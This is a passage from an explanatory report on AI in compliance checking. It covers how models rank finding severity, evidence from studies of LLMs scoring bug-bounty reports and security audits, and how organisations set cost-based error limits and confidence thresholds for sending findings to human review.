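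Vercel undid none of the first 671 changes that skipped review, which puts the true rate at no more than about 0.6%. It undid 2 of 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed. This is encouraging, but a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for a long time.

Fixed ranks are predictable, and persuasive wording in a document cannot change them, but they are crude. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in the payment code gets the same rank as rewriting how the code charges a card. An AI that ranks each case individually can tell these apart, but it may also wrongly rank the rewrite as harmless.

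### The findings that never get a rank

A system that ranks only the violations it reports assigns no severity to its "compliant" verdicts and accepts them all automatically, including the wrong ones.

*Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (Putra, Saputra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor with this gap. The auditor checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. One model looks for vulnerable code, and a second ranks the severity of what the first finds. Code that the first model classifies as safe never reaches the second. In a test of the whole system, the first model missed 2 of 44 flaws, so those two would have received no severity rank however accurate the second model was.

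The solution is to rank each requirement before the AI checks anything, and to give every verdict on that requirement at least the same rank. In Voboril's loan study, an expert considered 16 of the 36 rules critical, which comes to 176 of the 396 checks across 11 applications. If the bank sent all 176 to a person, including the "compliant" ones, every verdict on a critical rule would get human review, and more than half of the checks would not need it.

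This is more expensive than reviewing only reported violations, and most of the extra checks will confirm that nothing is wrong. It also means an error in one requirement's rank affects every case. But a list of requirements is short enough for several people to check carefully, while there are too many findings to check that way.

The labels in a published standard may not work as severity ranks. IT-Grundschutz divides its requirements into basic, standard and enhanced. The basic requirements are the minimum for every organisation and include not storing passwords in plain text. Breaking a basic requirement could do more harm than missing an enhanced one, so an organisation that treated "basic" as "low" would accept some of its most serious findings without review.

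### Bug bounties and the drift upwards

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested whether AI models could rank such reports. They took 240 reports from Huntr, a bug-bounty platform, for which the company and the reporter had agreed on all eight CVSS answers. Eight models scored the reports under up to four sets of instructions, making 30 combinations.

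The best combinations ranked 49.58% of the reports correctly, compared with 39.17% for always answering "Medium". Changing the instructions made little difference to the larger models. Training a small model on other reports raised its accuracy to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so this figure is probably too high.

The models scored between 45% and 91% of the reports too high, depending on the combination, although a small overestimate does not always change the rank. Between 5% and 42% of the scores were wrong by two ranks or more. When the instructions included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low.

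These models do not consistently err on the safe side. Given the same instructions, they rated between 2 and 46 reports Critical, when the correct number was 43. Qwen2.5-7B rated only two Critical, so it must have missed at least 41. GPT-3.5-turbo rated 46 Critical, but only 35% of its ranks were correct overall, so a nearly correct total is little evidence that a model picked the right reports.

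Feng and colleagues studied four reports closely and identified three causes:

- **Treating possible damage as actual damage.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned that the attacker could use this to plant a login key. The flaw itself revealed no data, so the correct answer for confidentiality was "none". Every model that gave a usable answer said "high".
- **Confusing the amount of damage with its scope.** The CVSS specification includes an example in which a flaw in Microsoft Word exposes all of a computer's system files. The damage is great, but it stays under one security authority, so the scope does not change. All eight models said that it did.
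- **Assuming the worst when information is missing.** Models often noted that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher score. A low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, and reports rarely contain it.

Four reports is a small sample, and the researchers did not count how often each cause occurred in the other 236. In compliance, the first cause could also have the opposite effect. People who report bugs usually earn more for severe ones, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, whereas a supplier filling in a security questionnaire has a reason to play it down. A model that follows the tone of the text might then rank the supplier's problems too low.

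Most of the eight models were old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, when GPT-3.5-turbo was already out of date. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, on four reports, three of which they had already studied closely. Given a calculator and the specification, it made no arithmetic mistakes. But when one report described how an attacker could change an account's email address without a password, the model inferred that the attacker could take over the whole account, which the reporter had never claimed. It scored this flaw 6.1, while Huntr's published score was 8.1 (High) and NVD's was 3.5 (Low). Huntr and NVD also disagreed on two of the other three reports. Some of the 50% error rate may therefore come from inconsistent official scores rather than from the models.

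### An entire IT-Grundschutz audit

Muth and Margraf tested an AI system on every main stage of an IT-Grundschutz audit. They used RecPlast, a fictional manufacturer for which the BSI has published a complete set of documents and expert answers. The five models were Claude 4.5 Haiku from Anthropic and four from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1), most of them small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. They scored each stage separately so that a mistake in one would not lower the score for the next.

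The models first had to list the company's 134 processes, programs, machines and rooms. The best model found 57%. The models then had to identify 881 dependencies, such as a program that needs a certain server. The highest score was 70%, which appears to include half credit for linking the right two things in the wrong way. This matters for ranking because protection needs pass along these links. If a model misses the link between payroll and its server, the server doesn't inherit payroll's rating, even if every other step is correct.

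The researchers split the ranking between a model and an ordinary algorithm. The model rated the business processes, which requires understanding what would happen if one failed, and the algorithm passed the ratings on. The table shows how many confidentiality ratings were right at each level and how many items got too little protection.

| Model | Normal | High | Very high | Rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
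| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 6.1% | 88.2% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 95.1% | 12.5% | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 96.3% | 12.5% | 15 |

GPT-4o mini rated almost everything "very high", so it rarely gave anything too little protection. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini rated most things "high" and missed most of the cases that should have been "very high". They look accurate because most of the correct ratings are "high", but a rule that always answered "high" would have done about as well.

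Results for availability were worse. Every model identified at least 97% of the very high cases but almost none of the 60 normal ones. An auditor the researchers interviewed said that, when in doubt, it is better to rate too high. That is reasonable for a few doubtful cases, but the models rated nearly half of the company too high.

Next, the models matched each component to the standard's modules, which are lists of requirements for things such as web servers. The best model found 74.5% of the correct matches, but only 38.6% of its suggestions were right. When a model misses a module, the AI never gives a verdict on any of that module's requirements.

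In the final check, the models decided whether RecPlast met each of 3,497 requirements. Always answering "yes" would have been right 82% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model, at 32%, followed by GPT-4o mini at 21% and gpt-oss-120b at 19%.

| Is the requirement met? | Correct number | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | gpt-oss-120b | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 2,854 | 1,212 | 1,125 | 1,247 | 249 |
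| No | 97 | 1,634 | 1,477 | 1,457 | 2,143 |
| Partially | 166 | 389 | 354 | 384 | 709 |
| Dispensable | 380 | 262 | 541 | 409 | 396 |

Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find relevant passages but could not tell whether a passage proved that the company had carried out a measure or merely mentioned it. The company was invented, so its documents may also contain less proof than a real company's would, which would make some of the "no" answers defensible.

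GPT-4.1 reported 1,634 unmet requirements when there were 97, so reviewers would have had to clear more than 1,500 false alarms. Reviewing every reported problem would still have left errors among the "yes" verdicts. At 32% accuracy, GPT-4.1 gave at most about 1,137 correct answers, so at least 75 of its 1,212 "yes" verdicts were wrong. Some of these errors may have been harmless because the requirements were dispensable, but a system that ranked only reported problems would have accepted all the wrong "yes" verdicts.

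### Smart contracts and the drift to the middle

The models that Putra and colleagues tested made a different mistake. Their own system, which used very small models trained for the purpose, detected vulnerable code with 98.25% accuracy but rated severity correctly in only 64.58% of cases. This was still the best severity result in the study. Always answering "medium" would have been right 55.56% of the time, and several larger models got exactly that score.

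The researchers call this *severity centrality bias*, a tendency to choose the middle rank when unsure. Three of the larger models put 29 or 30 of the 30 low-severity flaws in the medium group. The best system was better at recognising low-severity flaws, but not at recognising serious ones:

| Correct rank | Ranked low | Ranked medium | Ranked high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (30 flaws) | 18 | 11 | 1 |
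| High (34 flaws) | 2 | 21 | 11 |

Putra and colleagues suggest that models avoid extreme answers because training penalises them more heavily when they are wrong. A simpler explanation is that more than half of the flaws in the data were medium, so "medium" was the best guess for a model that could not tell how severe a flaw was. Krisper notes that human assessors also avoid the ends of a scale, and suggests adding an even more extreme rank so that they will use the one below it.

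The harm this does depends on which severity ranks the organisation sends to human review. If people review everything ranked medium or above, only 2 of the 34 high-severity flaws go unreviewed. If the organisation accepts medium findings automatically, 23 of the 34 go unreviewed, even though the model and its accuracy are the same.

### What each kind of error does to the system

Over-ranking fills the reviewers' queue. If RecPlast wanted a person to examine every system with a very high need for availability, that person should receive 39 systems, but most of the models would have sent more than half of the company's systems. Reviewers see these mistakes, so they can at least correct them.

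When the AI ranks a serious finding too low, the finding skips human review, and nobody corrects the rank unless a later check happens to include it. An organisation that learns only from its reviewers' corrections will therefore hear about many over-ranked findings but almost no under-ranked ones. If it responds by making the AI less cautious, it will reduce over-ranking but increase the under-ranking it can't see. Vercel partly avoids this by putting a link on every risk assessment, including the LOW ones, that engineers can use to report a wrong label.

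A ranking error matters most when it moves a finding into a different review tier. If people review all findings ranked critical or high, a critical finding ranked high still reaches a person, but a high finding ranked medium may not. Overall accuracy counts these two mistakes equally, so an organisation should separately count the serious findings ranked too low for human review.

### What can be done about it

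One remedy is to have the AI answer questions about a finding's attributes and let ordinary software calculate the rank. This eliminates arithmetic mistakes. For one set of eight answers, the formula gives a score of 10.0, but both DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B gave 9.8. Both scores are Critical, so the mistake did no harm, but a similar one near the boundary between two ranks could change the rank. Although newer models with a calculator may no longer need this help, reviewers will still benefit from seeing which answer produced the rank. The formula cannot correct a wrong answer, though. In the RecPlast test, an algorithm applied the inheritance rules, but many of the final ratings were wrong because the model had misjudged the processes at the start.

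Assessors need a policy for missing information. NVD assumes the worst case, so it gives a flaw a score of 10.0 if it knows nothing about it. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Tenable Network Security, Inc. as of 08/27/2025* (2025) records one flaw that the software's maker considered exploitable only from the same machine. NVD's analyst lacked the information to confirm this and rated the flaw as exploitable over a network. Feng and colleagues count this as an error when a model does it, because they interpret the CVSS rules to mean that assessors should score only what the evidence supports. Unlike NVD, Vercel's classifier chooses LOW if it finds no evidence of risk. That default is easier to justify for a software change, where the model can see every altered line, than for a contract with a missing annex.

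Ranking up is the safer policy for a tiered system, but it can give reviewers too many findings if most documents are incomplete. A more precise method is to let the AI mark an attribute as unknown, then calculate the rank with both the best and the worst possible value. If both results fall in the lower tier, the missing fact doesn't change how the organisation handles the finding. If they fall in different tiers, a person should review it. Feng and colleagues recommend human review for High and Critical candidates that depend on missing information. A tiered system already sends those to a person, so low-ranked findings with unknown attributes need the rule more.

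It also helps to separate whoever finds or causes a problem from whoever ranks it. Stark describes a policy at the software company Ona that forbids engineers from classifying their own changes as low-risk. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers to find problems in its code and a separate coordinating agent to judge how severe they are. The case for separating the two roles is strong when the finder stands to gain from the rank, as bug-bounty hunters do.

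There is less evidence that separation makes AI models more accurate. Putra and colleagues compared their chain of separate models with a single model. The chain was far better at detecting and explaining flaws, but the difference in severity ranking was small, and both ranked severity badly. Separation can also give whoever writes the summary a good deal of influence over the rank. When Feng and colleagues had an AI rewrite the report about the email flaw to separate the reporter's claims from the evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered its score from 6.1 to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which explicitly said that the reporter had not claimed an account takeover, had led to a score of 2.4.

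The most useful protection for a system that accepts low-ranked findings automatically is probably to give each requirement a fixed minimum rank, which the AI can raise but never lower. A wrong "compliant" on a sanctions rule would then still reach a person, however confident the model was. The AI could still under-rank a finding when a requirement that usually matters little matters a great deal in one case, such as a late review date on the policy that controls access to customer data.

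## How an organisation turns its risk tolerance into an error limit

Even if every finding had the right severity rank, an organisation would still have to decide how many wrong findings to accept. Most organisations start from a general statement about risk and have to turn it into a numerical error limit for each tier. That limit depends mainly on how much an error costs compared with a review, and on how often a reviewer would catch the error.

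### From a general statement to a number

Risk tolerance expresses an organisation's risk appetite as a measurable limit. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT, gives the example of a travel company whose AI chatbot answers questions and books trips. In its appetite statement, the company accepts a moderate level of risk from new technology if customers and efficiency benefit. In its tolerance statement, it requires an error rate below 1% for bookings and inquiries, limits downtime to 0.5% of operating hours, and commits to corrective measures if it exceeds either limit.

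Staff can check whether errors are below 1%, which they can't do with "moderate". But ISACA gives no reason for choosing 1%, and later in the same example the company aims for wrong answers in fewer than 0.5% of interactions. The limit also applies equally to all errors, although a flight booked for the wrong day costs a customer far more than a wrong answer about hand luggage. A compliance system with a single limit would have the same problem, so each tier needs its own limit.

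Official frameworks mostly leave organisations to set their own error limit. The best known is probably the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST is now revising. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because what is acceptable depends on the use. Where no guidelines exist, organisations should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. NAIAC (2023), an advisory committee to the US government, concluded that federal agencies could not rely on the framework for a risk tolerance and that the government would have to define its own. Singapore's financial regulator also lets firms vary their approach with their risk profile, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026).

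The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) sets out five levels of risk appetite, from "averse" to "eager", for subjects such as fairness, security and legal compliance. A department that is "cautious" about legal risk, for example, takes on only AI projects with little chance of a successful legal challenge. Staff then score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores.

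The lowest likelihood score covers everything under 5%, which is too coarse for single findings because error rates of 4% and 0.004% get the same score. The scale works better for the chance of an error over a year. If an organisation accepts 1,000 critical findings a month, each with a 0.0043% chance of being wrong, it has about a 40% chance of at least one error within a year. The toolkit would class that as "possible", not "rare". Anyone who copies an error rate per finding into a risk register will make the risk look much smaller than it is.

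### Who sets the limit and who pays for the errors

Under the UK government's toolkit, senior leaders set risk appetite and tolerance, and ideally the departmental board signs off the appetite. These decisions are better kept away from the team that runs the AI. In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk whenever its assessment leaves room for discretion. They say this became clear in discussions with risk and compliance practitioners. A compliance team with a backlog benefits immediately from a loose error limit, while the errors may only be discovered years later.

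The work could sensibly be divided the way large companies usually separate duties. The business team estimates what errors and reviews cost, the risk function challenges the estimates, the board approves the limit, and internal audit measures whether the system stays within it. The organisation should also set the limit before seeing the test results, because otherwise people will be tempted to choose one the system already meets. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that an organisation fix its limits in advance and, if no setting of the system meets all of them, conclude that the system does not qualify for automatic processing.

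If an organisation sets no error limit and lets an AI agent decide when to ask a person, the agent's own threshold becomes the limit by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models a series of decisions, each with a statement of how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They then worked out the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its decisions. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. If reviewers made no mistakes, a 53% threshold would make sense when an error cost about twice as much as a review, and a 91% threshold when it cost 11 times as much. Neither the size nor the design of a model predicted its threshold, so an organisation could not have guessed it. These are small or older models, but an organisation probably can't guess the thresholds of newer ones either.

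The people who set the error limit are often not the ones who suffer from the errors. NIST notes that the risk remaining after an organisation takes precautions falls directly on users and other affected people. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, criticised a draft of the framework on related grounds, asking NIST to address the conflict between profit-seeking organisations and a society whose members differ in how much risk they can tolerate.

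The error limit depends on whose losses the organisation counts. Suppose a wrong fraud flag freezes a customer's account. The bank spends 50 currency units resolving it by phone, and the customer pays 950 in late fees and penalties. If a review costs 30 and always catches the mistake, a bank that counts only its own loss would accept such flags without review until 60% of them were wrong. If it also counts the customer's loss, the limit falls to 3%.

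The UK toolkit uses separate scales for departments and citizens. A loss of £30,000 is "minor" for a department but "major" for a citizen, and each money band for citizens is a tenth of the department's. When a risk has several outcomes, staff can either weight them or use the highest score. The highest score is better here because weighting lets a small loss to the department dilute a large one to a citizen. One way to transfer risk, according to the toolkit, is to tell users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk. That may protect the organisation, but it shifts the loss to someone else without reducing it.

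### When a review is worth its cost

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. In its cost-based form, Chow's rule for deciding what to review is that the system should decline when the expected cost of answering is greater than the cost of declining. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general principle for errors with unequal costs, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting against the most likely answer. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

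For a compliance finding, the calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the finding is wrong.
- *L* is the cost of the error if nobody corrects it.
- *c* is the cost of a review.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of wrong findings that a reviewer corrects.

Accepting the finding without a check costs *p* × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus the errors that the reviewer misses, which is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

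*p* × *d* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c* / (*d* × *L*).

The invented example from earlier had a review cost of 30 and error costs from 100 to 1,000,000. These give the following break-even error rates:

| True rank | Cost of one error | Limit with a perfect reviewer | Limit with a 70% catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 100 | 30% | 43% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 3% | 4.3% |
| High | 30,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |
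| Critical | 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.0043% |

The limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so a single figure like ISACA's 1% works badly. It would be 30 times stricter than necessary for findings rated low and more than 300 times too lenient for those rated critical.

Worse reviewers lead to a looser limit. A review that misses 30% of errors is worth 30% less than one that catches them all, so the organisation should pay for fewer reviews, and at a catch rate of zero it should pay for none. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the priority for checking an AI output should depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about an error, as well as on the error's likelihood, its impact and the cost of checking. A manager could abuse this reasoning by citing poor reviewers as a reason to check less. It is usually better to improve the reviews, and measured catch rates vary enough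 to make that worth trying.

Reviewers can also make correct findings wrong. Lonkar's version of the rule accounts for these mistakes by using the total chance of an error after review. Suppose reviewers with a 70% catch rate wrongly change one in 10,000 correct findings, and each such change costs as much as an error they leave in place. The break-even rate for critical findings then rises from 0.0043% to about 0.019%, because the new mistakes cancel out some of the benefit of review. The break-even rates for low and medium findings barely change.

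*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines when an expert should check a model's daily predictions of whether a river is too warm for salmon. Review raises overall accuracy only if the expert is more accurate than the model on the cases the expert receives. In the paper's test, the predicted break-even accuracy for the expert was about 93%, and in simulations with reviewers of different accuracy it fell between 90% and 95%.

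They also set separate limits for the two kinds of error. They assumed that missing a warm day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as having to do three. If the reviewer is never wrong, a prediction that the river is safe needs review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, while a prediction that it is too warm needs review only when that chance is above 33%. Compliance teams should also set separate limits, because a wrong "compliant" on a data-protection clause usually does far more harm than a wrong "non-compliant". The "compliant" verdict therefore needs the stricter limit, even when both verdicts concern the same requirement.

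### Why the break-even rate is a poor target

A tier whose findings are all exactly at the break-even error rate saves nothing. With perfect reviewers, the expected cost of errors would be 30 per accepted finding, the same as the cost of reviewing it. Across the 9,000 findings accepted in the example, errors would cost 270,000 a month, which would cancel the whole saving.

The organisation therefore needs to cap each tier's average error rate below the break-even rate. Suppose that 6,000 of the 9,000 findings are ranked low and 3,000 medium, and assume for now that every rank is correct. If the average error rates are a third of the break-even rates, or 10% for low and 1% for medium, errors cost 60,000 in the low tier and 30,000 in the medium tier. The organisation would save 180,000 a month compared with a perfect review of every finding.

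An average can also hide findings that need a check. A medium tier with an average error rate of 3% might contain 2,700 findings that are wrong 1% of the time and 300 that are wrong 21% of the time. Reviewing the 300 would cost 9,000 and could prevent errors costing 63,000. The organisation should therefore apply the break-even rate to each finding, or to each group of similar findings, and use a confidence threshold to enforce it. The lower limit applies to the tier as a whole.

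The rule also doesn't establish that the remaining errors are acceptable. A low finding that is wrong 40% of the time is not worth sending to a 70% reviewer, but a finding that unreliable has little value. If a tier has more errors than the organisation will tolerate and review costs too much, the organisation can improve the AI, rewrite an unclear compliance rule, or stop using AI for that check.

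### The price of a finding ranked too low

Each of these limits is appropriate only if the finding is ranked correctly. If a critical finding is in the low tier, the organisation applies a limit of 30% where it should apply 0.003%.

Suppose first that every under-ranked critical finding leads to the full loss of 1,000,000. Reviewers catch 70% of these findings, so reviewing one prevents an average loss of 700,000. Reviewing all 9,000 accepted findings costs 270,000 a month. That is worthwhile if they include more than about 0.39 under-ranked critical findings a month, or one in 23,000, and in the example they include five. On these assumptions, the organisation saves 270,000 a month by skipping review but loses 3.5 million that reviewers could have prevented.

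Assuming that all five are harmful is pessimistic, because some may be correct "compliant" verdicts that do no harm at any rank. The review is still worth its cost if, on average, about 8% of the five would lead to the full loss.

The same calculation shows how accurate the ranking has to be. If every under-ranked critical finding does harm, the AI has to put at least 99.6% of the example's 100 critical findings a month in the tier that people review. If only one in ten does harm, it has to put about 96% there. Vercel's classifier for software changes correctly classified about 92% to 93% of the most sensitive ones, which would be too low in either case. Even if every critical finding had the right rank, about 13 under-ranked high-severity findings a month would be enough to justify reviewing the 9,000.

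Instead of doing a full review, a reviewer could check only whether the rank fits the requirement, and not whether the verdict is right. This might take a tenth of the time. If it caught wrong ranks as often as a full review, it would pay for itself at one harmful under-ranked critical finding in about 230,000. Fixed minimum ranks for important requirements cost even less, because the organisation sets them only once.

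### Rates, counts, losses and the human standard

A rate, such as "no more than 1% of accepted findings may be wrong", is the easiest limit to understand and to compare between months, but it allows more harm as volume grows. If an organisation's accepted findings rise from 9,000 to 18,000, its errors can rise from 90 to 180 and still meet the limit.

The denominator matters even more, because a system can be accurate overall and still miss most violations. A limit on missed violations therefore has to be a share of the real violations, not of all findings. People also often confuse the error rate of automatically accepted findings with that of all findings, including the ones people have corrected. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a study of AI that works out patients' courses of treatment from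 their records, measured how much clinicians had to review to bring the error rate down to 5%. They had to review 82% of patients if they picked cases at random, 62% if they started with the cases in which the AI was least confident, and 45% if they used the researchers' own selection method. The 5% appears to cover all patients, reviewed or not. If every reviewed case was right, about 9% of the unreviewed ones were still wrong under the best method. An organisation that promises "5% error" should therefore specify which group it means, and find out beforehand how much review the promise requires.

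A limit set as a count, such as "no more than one escaped high-severity error a quarter", stays fixed when volume grows. It suits severe errors, because each one matters. But small counts vary a lot by chance, so one quarter's count doesn't show whether the system is safe or has got worse.

A limit on total loss caps the sum of all errors, each weighted by its cost. A monthly budget of 100,000 could cover 200 low errors, 50 medium ones and one high one. This lets the organisation trade one kind of error against another, and gives a finance director a figure to compare with other risks. The trade-off is also a weakness, because Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank a system above another that is better at what matters most. If critical findings have 10% of the weight in an accuracy score, a system that gets all of them wrong and everything else right scores 90%, which is higher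 than a system that is 85% accurate on everything.

The limit many managers would find most natural, "no worse than our staff", works better as a check on other limits than as the only one. NIST says that AI which replaces human work needs a human baseline, but warns that one is hard to establish because people and machines do tasks differently. Few organisations know their staff's error rate, and Caetano and colleagues point out that an organisation that has never measured its human decisions may not know how good they are. Even with a good measurement, the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. Ten employees who each make a few mistakes will usually make different ones, while an AI that misreads a rule may make the same mistake in every contract. The comparison is still worth making because it stops an organisation from demanding perfection of the AI while tolerating a 5%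 error rate from people.

### What factories and auditors do

Manufacturers have set defect limits by severity for decades. Under international sampling standards such as ISO 2859-1, a buyer and a factory agree on an acceptance quality limit, roughly the worst average defect rate that the buyer will tolerate over a continuing series of batches. Inspectors commonly class defects as critical, major or minor. On a toy, a sharp edge that could cut a child would be critical, a motor that doesn't run major, and a scratch in the paint minor. Buyers of consumer goods often choose limits of 2.5% for major defects and 4% for minor ones, and reject a batch if inspectors find even one critical defect.

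Lonkar's proposal for financial documents works the same way. It has separate "gates" for errors in items such as amounts, account identifiers and currencies, and a system must pass every gate, whatever its overall score. How critical an error is depends on the use. A wrong date may matter little in a search index but a great deal if it determines a filing deadline.

Financial auditors set a materiality level, the size of misstatement that could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They then work to a lower figure to leave room for errors they don't find. An auditor with a materiality level of 1,000,000 might work to 700,000. For each test, auditors also set a tolerable misstatement or, when testing whether staff followed a control, a tolerable rate of deviation. A compliance team could similarly leave a margin for violations that nobody discovers.

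Auditors also don't judge a misstatement by size alone. A small one can be material if it hides an illegal payment or turns a loss into a profit. The auditor sets the materiality level, not the company that prepared the accounts, which is some reason not to let the team that runs the AI set the error limit.

Neither precedent fits compliance findings perfectly. Inspectors can usually agree on whether a motor runs, but legal experts often disagree about whether a document complies. Auditors can also add up misstatements in money, which is harder to do with privacy breaches.

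### Objections to setting a number

Most of the costs are guesses, including the 1,000,000 for a critical error. Caetano and colleagues call the quantification of AI risk immature, inconsistent and prone to error. The cost of a review is easier to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. With that method, 20 minutes at 90 an hour gives the 30 used here.

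A rough estimate of the two costs is often good enough, because only their ratio matters. If a critical error costs a third of the estimate, the break-even rate with a perfect reviewer is 0.009%, and if it costs three times the estimate, the rate is 0.001%. No AI in the tests described earlier had an error rate close to either figure, so a person should check critical findings in both cases. The estimate matters more when the AI's error rate is close to the break-even rate. A medium finding with a 2% chance of error is worth accepting if an error costs 1,000, but not if it costs 3,000. An organisation can try several values, as Yu and colleagues did when they varied the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 reviews, and spend its time refining the estimates that change the decision.

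An organisation has to measure all its costs from the same starting point. Elkan shows how easily this goes wrong, using a published set of costs for bank loans in which refusing a good customer cost 1 (the lost profit) and refusing a bad one cost nothing. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way, so the two figures should have been equal. A compliance team would make a similar mistake if it counted the hours spent investigating false alarms both as a cost of error and as a cost of review.

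Some organisations would rather not put a price on errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes one alternative, which is to cap the share of cases that go to review and do as well as possible within the cap. This is practical when the number of reviewers is fixed, but it still involves an implicit guess about what an error costs. For example, a company that declines to spend 30 on checking a finding with a 1% chance of error is acting as if the error costs less than 3,000.

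A more serious objection is that expected cost doesn't distinguish many small losses from one enormous loss with the same total. Ten thousand low-severity errors and one critical error both cost 1,000,000 in the example, but a company may survive the first and not the second. Errors can also occur together. If one misread rule produces 50 wrong sanctions verdicts, the regulator may withdraw the company's licence, which costs far more than 50 separate fines. Setting a separate limit for each tier solves part of the problem, because good results on paperwork can't then make up for bad ones on sanctions. For losses that could destroy the organisation, the organisation should also use a much higher cost than the expected fine, and cap how many findings it accepts under one rule before someone checks a few of them.

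Other people object to putting a price on certain harms at all, such as reporting an innocent customer to the police or denying someone a benefit because of their ethnicity. Elkan would reply that costs don't have to be money and can be lost time or the severity of an illness. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the formula still trades one harm against another. The UK toolkit lists fairness and public trust among the impacts that staff can't quantify, and directs staff to agree on a score for them with experts and the people concerned. It seems better to leave findings that could cause these harms out of the calculation and always have a person check them, which the law may require for some decisions anyway. But these reviews take time away from other people's cases, so an organisation that exempts too many harms from the calculation will end up rushing the reviews of all of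 them.

An organisation cannot verify that it has met a limit of zero serious errors, because finding none in a sample doesn't mean there are none. Lonkar calculates that an organisation would have to check about 2,995 findings, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. That calculation assumes independent errors, and findings from similar documents would require a larger sample. Many organisations would still like to declare "zero tolerance" for serious errors, which is understandable as a statement of appetite, and the UK toolkit's "averse" level uses similar language. NIST adds that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because it wastes resources that could go to the worst risks.

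Zero tolerance makes more sense as a rule for responding to errors than as a claim that they never happen. A factory with a limit of zero critical defects rejects a batch if it finds even one, such as a sharp edge, in the sample. If one critical error gets through, an organisation could likewise stop automatically accepting findings for that requirement until someone has found the cause.

To show that its error rate on critical findings is below even the break-even limit of 0.003%, the organisation in the example would need about 100,000 checked findings with no errors. At 100 critical findings a month, collecting them would take 83 years, so the organisation cannot use its own evidence to justify accepting critical findings automatically.

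## How a threshold decides which findings are accepted automatically

Low and medium findings have looser error limits, which an organisation can test on a sample of realistic size. The organisation enforces such a limit with a threshold on the confidence score. Software accepts every finding that scores at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. How well this works depends on where the score comes from and how the organisation chooses the threshold.

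### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to have the model output one with its finding, such as "non-compliant, 92%". The score can also come from token probabilities. An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, so if it gives "compliant" 0.92 and "non-compliant" 0.08, the score is 92%. A third option is to repeat the check several times, or run it on several models, and use the share of runs that agree as the score.

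The usual advice was to prefer token probabilities, because models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence and to favour a few round numbers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that this advice no longer holds for the newest models. In OpenAI's GPT-5 series, stated confidence held up better than token probabilities on subjective questions. Hsiao could compare the two only on OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's Claude has never provided token probabilities and Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. An organisation that bases its threshold on token probabilities could therefore lose its confidence score when it upgrades the model.

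The wording of the instructions also affects how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Hsiao told models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. The average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.9% to 3.8% on fact-checking tasks. Older models became less accurate with the same instructions, so an organisation should test such a prompt on its own model before using it.

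*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces a confidence score based on agreement. The method shows a model examples of one person's judgements before asking for its own, does this for each of five people, and averages the probabilities. When GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, compared chatbot answers, this cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 22 percentage points to 9.5. The method needs five calls to the model per finding.

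Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when they make the same mistakes. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), three LLMs read descriptions of grants to American universities and decided whether each grant was for research. All three differed from the human answer on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent.

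### Measuring and repairing calibration

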